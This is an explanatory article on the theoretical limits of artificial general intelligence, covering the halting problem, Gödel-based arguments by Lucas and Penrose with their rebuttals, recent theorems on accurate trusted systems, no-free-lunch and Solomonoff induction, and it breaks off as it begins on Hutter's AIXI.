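# What artificial general intelligence can and cannot do: limits from computability, data and computing power

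## What it means to say a machine cannot do something

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a general AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts in almost all domains. There is no agreed test for either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, nevertheless reports that many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a concrete target for the next decade.

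People have long claimed, for very different reasons, that there are things no machine can do. Some of these claims are theorems from the 1930s about step-by-step procedures of any kind. Others concern the design of present-day language models, the speed of light, the amount of text that people have written, or the electricity that a data centre can draw. People say "cannot" in all these cases, although a limit set by logic is permanent and one set only by the price of chips may be gone by 2030.

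### Algorithms and the machines that run them

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone can carry out without judgement or luck. Long division is an algorithm. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave this loose idea a precise form, now called a Turing machine. The machine has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At every step it is in one of finitely many states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. If the table has no rule for that combination, the machine stops. A laptop is vastly faster, but it cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

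The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following a definite procedure with unlimited paper and time. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "definite procedure" is an informal notion, and nobody can prove that an informal notion matches a formal one. The evidence for it is that the other definitions of computability logicians proposed, including one by the American Alonzo Church, all turned out to describe exactly the same functions. A problem is computable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

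People often also use the name "Church-Turing thesis" for a much stronger claim, that a computer can simulate every physical process. The thesis itself concerns only procedures that someone could write down, so it could be true even if the stronger claim is false. Genewein and colleagues assume the stronger claim for processes with finite resources and describe it as a widely accepted conjecture. They mention the physicist Roger Penrose as a dissenter, since he has proposed that consciousness may need new physics that no algorithm reproduces. The stronger claim is needed to extend limits on algorithms to every conceivable machine or to the human brain. Those limits apply to today's AI without it, because a language model is an algorithm, a very long series of additions and multiplications run on ordinary chips.

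### The halting problem

The best-known of these limits concerns a modest question: will a given program ever stop? Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, an introduction to logic for lawyers, give three small programs to show how the difficulty arises. One takes a whole number and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0. It obviously stops. Another adds 1 for as long as the number equals itself, and it obviously never stops. The last halves the number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. From 3 it goes through 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. Mathematicians have tried this program on astronomically large numbers and it has stopped every time, but nobody has proved that it always will. (That it does is the Collatz conjecture.)

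Turing's theorem is that no program can settle the question for all programs and all inputs. The proof is short.

1. Suppose that someone has written such a program, H. It takes the text of any program X and any input Y, always finishes, and outputs 1 if X stops on Y and 0 if X runs forever.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program X, D runs H to find out whether X stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs 1, D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs 0, D stops.
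3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, then H must have output 0, which means that D runs forever. If D runs forever, then H must have output 1, which means that D stops.
4. Both cases are contradictory. Everything in D apart from H is trivial to write, so H cannot exist.

A program can take its own text as input because that text is a file like any other. A word counter, for example, can count the words in its own file. The proof also makes no assumption about how H works, so the same contradiction follows whether H is a list of rules or a neural network of any size.

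Joosten and Montoya García stress that, despite the theorem, one can often prove that a particular program, such as one that computes tax returns, stops on a particular input. For any program that does stop, running it will eventually show this, but waiting can never establish that a program will run forever.

Five years before Turing, the logician Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof. A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, is that any consistent formal system has statements it can neither prove nor refute, provided that an algorithm can list its axioms and that one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic in it. Arithmetic with addition alone has a complete set of axioms, but the theorem applies once multiplication is included. Adding an unprovable statement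 as a new axiom does not remove the limit, because the enlarged system has unprovable statements of its own.

### Undecidable, intractable, unaffordable

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The halting problem is the standard example. (Logicians also call a single statement undecidable when a given formal system can neither prove nor refute it, which is a different matter.)

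A problem is intractable if an algorithm can solve it, but the time needed in the worst case (the hardest inputs of a given size) grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*³. In exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, each unit added to *n* multiplies the number of steps. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million steps and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

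P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers come with short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The travelling salesman problem, which asks whether a round trip through a set of places can be made within a given distance, is in NP because a proposed route is easy to check. Finding the shortest route and proving that it is the shortest can be much harder. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Researchers needed another fourteen months to prove that no shorter one existed, and the full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. Every problem in P is also in NP, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved whether the two classes are the same. Calling the travelling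 salesman problem intractable therefore assumes that they differ, as most specialists believe.

A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve. Joosten and Montoya García imagine a law requiring a divorcing couple to divide their goods so that the two shares differ by as few euros as possible. With 1,000 items there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible divisions, far more than there are particles in the visible universe, and they conclude that the task is not feasible. But it is feasible for ordinary prices. Suppose each item is priced in whole euros and everything together is worth a million. A program can take the items one at a time and keep a list of the totals that one partner's share could reach so far. The list never grows much beyond a million entries, so 1,000 items take about a billion steps, which a laptop completes in seconds. This method becomes impractical only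 when the prices have very many digits. To prove that a problem is hard, one has to show that no fast method exists. Mathematicians have done this for some problems, but not for the famous ones in NP.

Experts can also misjudge what a machine cannot do. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found a method for solving 3-SAT faster than a widely used hypothesis allows. 3-SAT is a standard NP problem about satisfying a long list of logical conditions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) puts the running time of OpenAI's method at roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), which grows more slowly than any exponential but much faster than any polynomial. The two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

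A task is unaffordable if an algorithm could complete it but nobody can pay for the computing. Computing is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, in the format that computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers to fit data. Inference compute is the number of FLOP used each time the finished model runs, including any long reasoning before an answer. These limits shift as computing gets cheaper, which no theorem prevents. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, a figure they consider conservative. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000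 in ten. The estimate extends recent trends, which could stop.

The class a task belongs to can depend on how one describes it. Real computers have finite memory, and the halting problem is decidable for a program that has *n* bits of memory in total and takes no further input. The memory has only 2ⁿ possible arrangements, so a program that is still running after more steps than that has returned to an earlier arrangement and will loop forever. But a single kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ arrangements, so a checker that relied on this method would be logically possible but would need an impossible amount of computation.

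### Four questions for any claimed limit

Genewein and colleagues list limits from logic, complexity and physics side by side, and they concede that the list does not easily show whether a superintelligence could, for instance, cure ageing or simulate a full human brain. To get from a general limit to a particular task, one has to ask how far the limit reaches:

- Does it hold for all inputs, or only for the worst ones?
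- Does it hold only for a machine that must never make an error?
- Does it hold for people as well?
- Does it hold for every possible machine, or for one design?

A software company or a regulator might want a program that checks other programs for endless loops. Turing's theorem shows that any such checker will fail on some programs, but not how often programmers write such programs. A company could also accept only programs in which the number of times each loop will run is fixed in advance. All such programs stop, so the checker only has to confirm that a program has this form.

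Whether the checker may make mistakes matters more. Suppose it reports an endless loop whenever a program is still running after an hour. It then always gives a verdict, but it is wrong about programs that take longer than an hour to stop. Or suppose it reports "stops" or "loops" only when it has found a proof, and otherwise reports "unknown". Then it is never wrong, but it sometimes leaves its user without an answer. Both checkers are possible, and Turing ruled out only a checker that always gives a correct verdict.

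Human reviewers have no known way to avoid this difficulty. The Collatz program is a few lines long, and mathematicians still don't know whether it always stops. The theorem therefore gives people no advantage over machines unless people have some insight that no algorithm can reproduce, which would need a separate argument.

The halting limit applies to every program that a computer can run, now or later, whatever its design. Rice's theorem extends it from halting to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Only a device that could compute more than a Turing machine would be exempt. A limit on one design is much weaker, because engineers can change the design or connect the system to another tool.

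### Which AGI is supposed to be impossible?

Whether a limit counts against AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Genewein and colleagues mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They picture intelligence as average performance across all computable tasks, and they leave the threshold vague because intelligence in this sense is a matter of degree. They set a far higher bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They hold that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Arguments that AGI is impossible sometimes rest on stricter definitions. One requires an AGI to match people on every instance of every task, and another requires it to produce something wholly new.

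The fact that no program solves the halting problem does not rule out AGI on the median-human definition. The median human does not solve it either, and a system may fail at some tasks and still qualify.

If AGI must match people on every instance, the argument has some force. For any checker that never gives a wrong verdict, the construction in Turing's proof yields a program that runs forever but on which the checker gives no verdict. A person who knows how the checker works, and knows that it is never wrong, can work out that the program runs forever. The person therefore succeeds on an instance where the machine fails, and under this definition one instance is enough. A second checker could handle the case, and people fail on countless cases themselves, but the definition counts only the failures of the machine under test.

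Whether a machine can produce something "wholly new" depends on what "new" means. If nothing that follows by rule from a program's code, data and input counts as new, then no program can ever produce anything new, but this is true by definition, and no theorem or experiment could bear on it. If "new" means that no person had it before, the question is empirical, and the 3-SAT algorithm, if it survives review, is evidence that machines can produce new things.

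## Arguments from Gödel and Turing that machines cannot match people

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" that Gödel's theorem proves no machine can be a complete model of a human mind. If he was right, the theorem limits machines but not people, and no improvement in chips or design could close the gap. Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books, and computer scientists have since applied the same mathematics to AI systems.

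### Lucas's argument

The argument depends on how Gödel proved his theorem. For any formal system F of the kind the theorem covers, Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is mechanical and F contains enough arithmetic to do it. That amounts to proving the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

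Lucas reasoned from there as follows:

1. A machine follows fixed rules from a fixed starting point, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that models a mind must be capable of elementary arithmetic. It must also be consistent, because in standard logic every statement whatever follows from a contradiction.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a statement G that this machine cannot produce as true.
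4. A person standing outside the system can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

Lucas imagined a contest in which a mechanist, someone who holds that the mind is a machine, names a particular machine, and Lucas then finds a true statement, G, that the machine cannot prove. The mechanist may add G as an axiom, or add a routine that generates such statements, but the result is a new machine with a G of its own. Lucas thought that the mind could always find such a statement for the next machine, not that one statement would work against all machines.

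The problem is premise 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove that too. Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a complete proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986. To go further than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so this knowledge cannot come from F.

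The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made this point in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument. Suppose a machine T reproduces a mathematician's abilities exactly. She can prove that if T is consistent, then G is true, but so can T. To prove G outright, she would have to prove that T is consistent, which Putnam thought she probably could not do for such a complex machine. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person could be a machine without being able to find out which one, and would then not know which G to affirm.

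Lucas answered that the mechanist must vouch that the machine is consistent, since an inconsistent machine could not model a mind, and that he could then rely on that assurance. But the assurance could be wrong, and a mechanist can also claim only that *some* machine models the mind. That may be true even if nobody can specify the machine or vouch for its consistency.

### People make mistakes too

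Turing had dealt with an argument of this kind in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He accepted that every particular machine has limits, but replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. He thought people give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pride in finding a machine's mistake. He also noted that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once, since another may be cleverer. In a 1947 lecture, he had argued that the theorems come close to showing that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent, but do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes mistakes.

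This puts premise 2 in doubt. If people are inconsistent, a machine that models them need not be consistent either. Lucas replied that human contradictions are like a machine's occasional malfunctions, not its normal operation. People who notice that they have contradicted themselves withdraw a claim, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement.

But a program can also retract statements. It can search its own conclusions for contradictions, drop the assumption that led to one, and continue without anyone knowing whether the remaining assumptions are consistent. The statements such a program accepts on a given day are not the theorems of a fixed formal system, so the argument already fails at premise 1.

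The history of logic also gives little reason to think that people can recognise consistency by insight. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, built arithmetic on axioms he took to be truths of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction. George Boolos pointed out in 1990 that mathematicians cannot simply see that standard set theory is consistent, although they rely on it.

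Critics have also built a statement like G for Lucas himself: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." He contradicts himself if he asserts it, but if he doesn't, it is true and everyone else can assert it. His defenders reply that Lucas can recognise that the sentence is true by considering it from another point of view. A machine could similarly report on a second output channel what it cannot consistently report on the first. But neither Lucas nor the machine can consistently assert the corresponding sentence about everything it ever reports, on any channel.

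### Penrose's versions

Mathematicians can convince one another by proof. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that if each of them uses an algorithm to judge mathematical truth, the algorithms must therefore be equivalent. If mathematicians knew this common algorithm and trusted it, they could write down its Gödel statement and see that it is true, which the algorithm could not. The algorithm would therefore have to be so obscure that nobody could know it to be valid. Penrose could not believe this, because anyone can check the steps of a proof. But the supposed algorithm would have to describe the brain processes that make a step look obvious, and those are hidden.

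*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) gives a cleaner version, based on halting. Let A be a procedure that contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given program number *q* and input *n*, A stops only when it has established that program *q* runs forever on *n*. Suppose that A is sound, meaning that it is never wrong. Now run A only on pairs of equal numbers, (*n*, *n*). This procedure takes a single input, so it is on the list of programs, say as number *k*. Running program *k* on input *k* is therefore the same as running A on (*k*, *k*). If this computation stopped, A would have established that it never stops, which would be false. Since A is sound, the computation never stops, and so A cannot establish that it runs forever. Anyone who knows that A is sound can establish this by following the same reasoning.

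Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they can know to be sound. This follows, but it is weaker than the claim that they use no algorithm. They could be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they cannot know to be sound.

Penrose tried to close both gaps. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky objected that people believe false things, so human mathematics need not be consistent. Penrose replied that mathematicians' mistakes do not matter because they can be corrected, and that only the truths mathematicians regard as unassailable count. Frege's case weakens this reply, since an axiom can seem beyond doubt for years before someone finds the contradiction. Mathematicians can also correct errors as they find them without knowing that none remain.

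Penrose offered a more ambitious argument for algorithms whose soundness is unknown. A mathematician supposes that some system F exactly captures her reasoning. She trusts her reasoning, so on this supposition she takes F to be sound. Then F′, which is F plus the supposition, is also sound, and she can see that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ can prove everything she can infer from the supposition, and it cannot prove that statement. Because she reaches this contradiction without knowing any details of F, Penrose argued that no such system can exactly capture her reasoning.

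David Chalmers replied in 1995 that Penrose's contradiction arises from a person's trust in her own soundness, whether or not she is a machine. A simplified form of his reply uses the sentence S, "I will never be certain of S." Someone who is certain that she is sound can reason that if she became certain of S, S would be false, and she would be certain of a falsehood. She takes herself to be sound, so she rules this out and concludes that she will never be certain of S, which makes S true. She is now certain of S, which is a contradiction. This reasoning does not assume that she is a machine, so Penrose's contradiction gives her no more reason to deny that she is a machine than to deny that she knows she is sound.

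Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford came to a similar view in 1998. They wrote that a person has to know that a system is consistent before accepting its Gödel statement, and that people cannot prove their own consistency. They suspected that the brain runs an inconsistent algorithm, and cited apparent contradictions in Penrose's own writings as evidence.

Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it, though they disagree about which step fails. It still has followers, and *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* uses Penrose's argument to motivate several theses about the "noncomputable essence" of AGI. If people do not know that their own reasoning is sound, Gödel's theorems do not support those theses, which then need other evidence, for example of a physical process in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce.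 *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also concludes that AGI is impossible, but it argues from the different claim that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems engineers would have to model to build it.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture of 1951. Either the human mind surpasses every finite machine even within pure mathematics, he argued, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve. (Both could be true.)

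Suppose people had unlimited time and made no errors. If no machine could list everything they could prove, then the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine could, then Gödel's theorem supplies a true statement that is missing from the list, which people could therefore never prove. Gödel favoured the first alternative because he believed that human reason can in principle answer the questions it poses, but he claimed to have proved only that one of the two must hold. Lucas and Penrose need to rule out problems that people could never solve, and nobody has done so.

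The either-or is also about an idealised mind. All the mathematics people have written down is a finite text, which a trivial program could print. Even if an ideal mathematician with endless time would surpass every machine, it would not follow that any living mathematician does.

### A theorem about accurate and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, avoid the question of whether people know themselves to be sound. They ask what people can do if they assume that a particular AI system is never wrong. Their result, which they first circulated in 2025, rests on exact definitions:

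- An **AI system** takes an instance of a task and either gives an answer or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know". It may make random choices.
- The system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer. If it makes random choices, any answer that it gives with a probability above zero must be correct.
- A group of people **trust** the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption can come from a proof, from testing or from both, and it can be mistaken.
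- The system is a **human-level reasoner** if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system can solve that instance with a probability above zero.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. One that is accurate and trusted is not a human-level reasoner.

The proof uses the task of checking whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. Take first a system A that always finishes and makes no random choices. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, which they call Gödel_program, that works like this:

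1. Run A on the text of this very program.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. If A outputs anything else, return 0 and stop.

If A outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore does not give this output, so the program goes to line 3 and stops, which makes it well-behaved. The output "not well-behaved" would then be false, so an accurate A must output "don't know". People who trust A can follow the same short argument, with "A is accurate" as a premise, and conclude that the program is well-behaved.

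The full version also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes never finish. The program now takes two inputs, a program P and a trace T, which is a step-by-step record of A's work on P.

1. Check that T is a valid record of A running on P. If it is not, return 0.
2. If T ends with the verdict "well-behaved", and P can take the pair (P, T) as its input, run P on that pair and return P's output with the word "Not" in front.
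3. If T ends in any other way, return 0.

The checks always finish, because T is a finite record. Gödel_program runs P only after A has declared P well-behaved. If A is accurate, P then stops, so Gödel_program always stops.

Suppose a trace records A giving the verdict "well-behaved" for Gödel_program itself. If Gödel_program receives its own text and this trace as input, line 2 requires it to return its own output on that input with "Not" in front. This is impossible, because no output equals itself with an extra word. An accurate A therefore has zero probability of giving this verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan state this step for every A, but it requires A to be accurate. With an inaccurate A, the program could call itself forever and never produce an output, so there would be no contradiction. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes accuracy.

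The same idea works for planning, which here means finding a sequence of moves from a start to a goal or proving that none exists. The steps of a program become the moves, and its stopping becomes the goal. The basic form of the argument is very close to Penrose's 1994 construction, with "accurate and trusted" in place of "known to be sound".

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for finite problems, which a machine could always solve by brute force. They use a program that runs A on the question of whether the program itself will stop within *T* steps. If A outputs "no", the program stops at once. An early "no" would therefore be wrong, because the program would then stop within the limit. So A must either run for nearly *T* steps or abstain, while a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program does not stop in time. If *T* is 10³⁰ and A runs at a billion steps a second,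 A needs about 30 trillion years to answer.

### Systems that may be wrong sometimes

This definition of accuracy is very strict, and Panigrahy and Sharan relax it in one version of the theorem. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it has a probability *p* above zero of outputting "halts" for a program, the program's own probability of halting is within 0.25 of *p*, and likewise for "does not halt". They show that for every calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 99%, yet the system never outputs "halts" for it.

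The program repeatedly runs A on the program's own text and compares how often A outputs "halts" with how often a fair coin comes up heads. A statistical procedure picks the more frequent of the two with at most a 1% chance of error. The program loops forever if the procedure picks "halts" and stops if it picks heads.

- If *p* is above 0.5, the program stops with a probability of at most 1%, far below *p*.
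- If *p* is exactly 0.5, the comparison has at most a 10% chance of ever finishing, so the program stops with a probability of at most 10%, which is again too low.
- If *p* is between 0 and 0.5, the program stops with a probability of at least 99%, which is too high.

Only *p* = 0 remains, and then the program halts with probability at least 99%. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains. Strictly, the definition also lets A output "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, but A still never gives the right answer.

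Panigrahy and Sharan require the probabilities to fit for every single program, which is stricter than the usual meaning of calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, even if she is badly wrong about one particular day. Under the stricter requirement, one specially built program is enough to break the condition. A system calibrated only on average could wrongly answer "halts" for this program and still be calibrated.

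### Does the theorem separate people from machines?

Panigrahy and Sharan claim a separation between people and any AI system, A, that is both accurate and trusted. They do not claim that people surpass all machines, and they say their aim differs from Lucas and Penrose's. A machine could also do the person's part in the proof. If a second machine, B, is given the premise that A is accurate, it can go through the same short proof and output "well-behaved" for the program built around A.

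A cannot use the premise that it is accurate. If A were given this premise and used it to reach the verdict "well-behaved", the program would loop and A would no longer be accurate. This problem affects only A, and any other person or machine that trusts A can answer correctly.

Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate this kind of reply and point out that an improved system has its own Gödel_program. B does have one, but people are in the same position. A program could send its own text to a mathematician called Alice, ask her whether it will stop, loop forever if she answers yes, and stop if she answers anything else or does not reply within a day. If Alice never makes a false claim, she cannot answer yes, but her colleague Bob, who trusts her, can work out that the program will stop. The theorem as stated requires A to be a program, which Alice may not be, but the reasoning requires only that the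 program can get her answer.

No individual person could meet the definition of a human-level reasoner, either. Under that definition, a system must be able to solve every instance for which *some* person has a provably correct solution. Nobody can do this for all of mathematics, and Alice, if she is accurate and trusted, cannot do it even in principle. The median-human definition of AGI does not require this ability.

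The remaining result is about guarantees, much as Turing suggested in 1947. An error-free system must leave some questions open, including some that look easy to the people who rely on it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their examples are worst cases and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that query an AI system about themselves may become less far-fetched as such systems become more general.

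### Can an algorithm create something new?

Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, claim to have formally proved a much broader result, that no algorithm can demonstrate functional capabilities it did not have at the start. They define AGI as the ability to be creative and innovate in a field in a way that "unlocks new and previously unknown functional capabilities in that field". They take this definition from earlier work and consider it the best expression of what leading AI developers mean by the term. They conclude that an AI model can show only the capabilities it already has, along with combinations and permutations of them, and so cannot be truly creative in science, engineering, art or sport.

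The conclusion depends on a change in the meaning of "new". A capability is new in the definition if the *field* did not have it before, but new in the theorem if the *algorithm* did not have it before. Suppose a program finds a way to fold proteins that no biologist knew of. The method is new to biology even if it was in some sense latent in the program, so the program would meet the definition of AGI without violating the theorem. To rule this out, one would have to show that the field already knows whatever is latent in a program. That is plainly false, because people often cannot tell what even a short program will do, as the Collatz program shows.

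The theorem is true by definition if everything that a program will ever do counts as "present" in it from the start. If only the capabilities that someone deliberately wrote into the program count, the theorem is false. A few lines of code can generate every possible program in order of length, and sooner or later they will print sorting methods and chess programs that nobody put there. (This would take far too long to be useful, but the theorem is about what is possible at all.)

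Anyone who grants that machines can combine a few basic instructions concedes even more, because those combinations are enough to compute everything that is computable. Every program is such a combination, and engineers can build all of a processor's logic from a single kind of gate.

Input raises a similar difficulty. A laptop sold without chess software can play chess after its owner installs a chess program. If the installed program does not count as part of the initial algorithm, the laptop has gained a new capability. If it does count, then so should a language model's training data and everything the model later reads or measures, and "already present" then includes whatever the model has learned from outside sources.

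The same standard would exclude people unless human thought is more than an algorithm. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, then a person's inventions were already present in their brain and experience in the same sense that a program's outputs were present in its code and data. Mappouras and Rossides discuss what their proof means for the origins of human intelligence, and someone could argue in reverse that people create new capabilities and so are not algorithms. But that argument needs a human invention that is not a combination of earlier capabilities, and examples are hard to find. Even the steam engine combined the boiler, the piston and the valve. Evolution raises the same problem. It produced the human brain from single cells through variation and selection, and a computer can carry out both. Either variation and selection can create new capabilities, in which case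 a program that uses them may do so too, or human intelligence was already present in the first cells.

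## Limits on what any learning system can learn

Most AI systems today get their abilities from data. Engineers run a learning method on many examples, and the method adjusts the system until it does well on them. They don't write rules for recognising a cat or finishing a sentence. The system must then handle cases that were not among the examples. Several theorems concern this step from seen to unseen cases, and some cover every possible learning method, including those not yet invented.

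### The no-free-lunch theorem

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, no learning method does better on average than any other on unseen cases if all possible problems are equally likely.

Three switches, each off (0) or on (1), have eight possible settings, from 000 to 111. A function gives a yes-or-no answer for each setting, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. Suppose a learner has seen the answers for the six settings from 000 to 101, and they are no, no, no, yes, no, yes. The rule "yes if at least two switches are on" fits these answers, but so do three other functions, because there are four ways to answer the two remaining settings, 110 and 111.

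One learner adopts the rule and answers "yes" to both. Another expects the pattern to break and answers "no" to both.

| True answers for 110 and 111 | Correct guesses by "yes, yes" | Correct guesses by "no, no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both learners average 50%, as would any other pair of guesses or tossing a coin. Seeing a seventh answer would not help either learner predict the eighth.

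This follows from the assumption that all functions are equally likely, which is the same as settling each answer by a separate coin toss. The answers already seen then carry no information about the rest, so neither people nor machines could learn to predict them. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, and a function drawn at random almost certainly has no description much shorter than the full table of answers.

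Real-world problems have regularities. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and chess players move their bishops diagonally. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that although no model is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem, a good model exists for any particular computable function. A learner needs a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some of the answers that fit the data over others. A convolutional neural network, for instance, detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which suits natural images. Following the philosopher David Hume, Guerzhoy adds that whether learning from experience works at all depends on what the universe happens to be like. Showing that a machine cannot learn something in our universe therefore requires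 evidence about how that universe behaves.

### AGI relative to a range of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against a popular definition of AGI as a system that can learn any task from data. If all learners are equally good on average over all tasks, a system can be a good learner only relative to a narrower range of tasks.

Majumdar therefore defines AGI as a relation among a system, a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a scoring method, and a budget of resources such as computing, memory and time. The system must also meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which means reaching a set score on all but a small share of tasks. Others include transfer from old tasks to new ones and robustness to small changes in a task.

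Under this definition, a system can be an AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can make a system stop being an AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. If a system fails on 2% of tasks and the tolerance is 5%, it still meets the breadth condition after any shift of up to three percentage points. The proof that robustness fails has a similar gap, because its last step is valid only if the tolerance is zero.

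Another of the theorems limits how much a system's average score on the *n* tasks it trained on can differ, in expectation, from its score on fresh tasks of the same kind. The gap is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* measures how much the trained system depends on the particular tasks it trained on. With 10,000 tasks and *I* = 50, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller *I* lowers this limit, which makes training scores a better guide to scores on fresh tasks. Majumdar concludes the opposite, that training scores are an unreliable guide when *I* is small.

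Majumdar also argues from Rice's theorem that no program can decide for every system whether it is an AGI. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, but these systems must keep to a budget. If the budget limits running time and the list of tasks is finite, one could in principle check a system by running it on every task.

The demand for a stated range of tasks is still reasonable despite these problems. Majumdar calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors" if they leave the tasks unstated, which is a fair complaint about vague forecasts. But a property can be relative and still be achievable. An electric car's range depends on the road and the weather, so manufacturers state it for a standard test. The median-human definition of AGI already refers to a range of tasks, the cognitive tasks that people do, although it doesn't specify their exact mix.

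### The best possible predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to learn from data when we know only that they follow some computable pattern. The learner considers all such patterns at once and gives the simpler ones more weight.

Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it a program whose bits come from coin tosses. Solomonoff's M(*x*) is the probability that its output begins with the string *x*:

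M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits, and the sum leaves out programs that only add bits to the end of one already counted. A particular 10-bit program has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit program about 1 in a million, so short programs contribute most to the sum. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(*x*1)/M(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1.

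This method, Solomonoff induction, is optimal in the sense that the length of any program that generates the data limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a program of *k* bits generates the data, and the predictor always guesses the more likely next bit. That program alone adds 2^(−*k*) to M, however long the data become. Each time the predictor is wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so M of the data so far at least halves. Since M starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 2^(−*k*), the predictor can be wrong at most *k* times. If a 1,000-bit program produces a trillion bits, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes. Solomonoff proved a related bound for data with a random element, provided an algorithm can compute the probabilities.

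No algorithm can compute M exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will ever print *x*, which is a form of the halting problem. But a computer can approximate M from below. It runs all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) to a running total whenever a new program has printed *x*. The total never falls, and it eventually gets arbitrarily close to M(*x*) without exceeding it. Nobody can compute how close it is at a given moment, because a short program that has printed nothing for a year may still print *x*. A prediction is a ratio of two values of M, so its estimate can fall as well as rise.

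### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

Around 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. In cycle *k*, with *m* as the last cycle, it chooses the action

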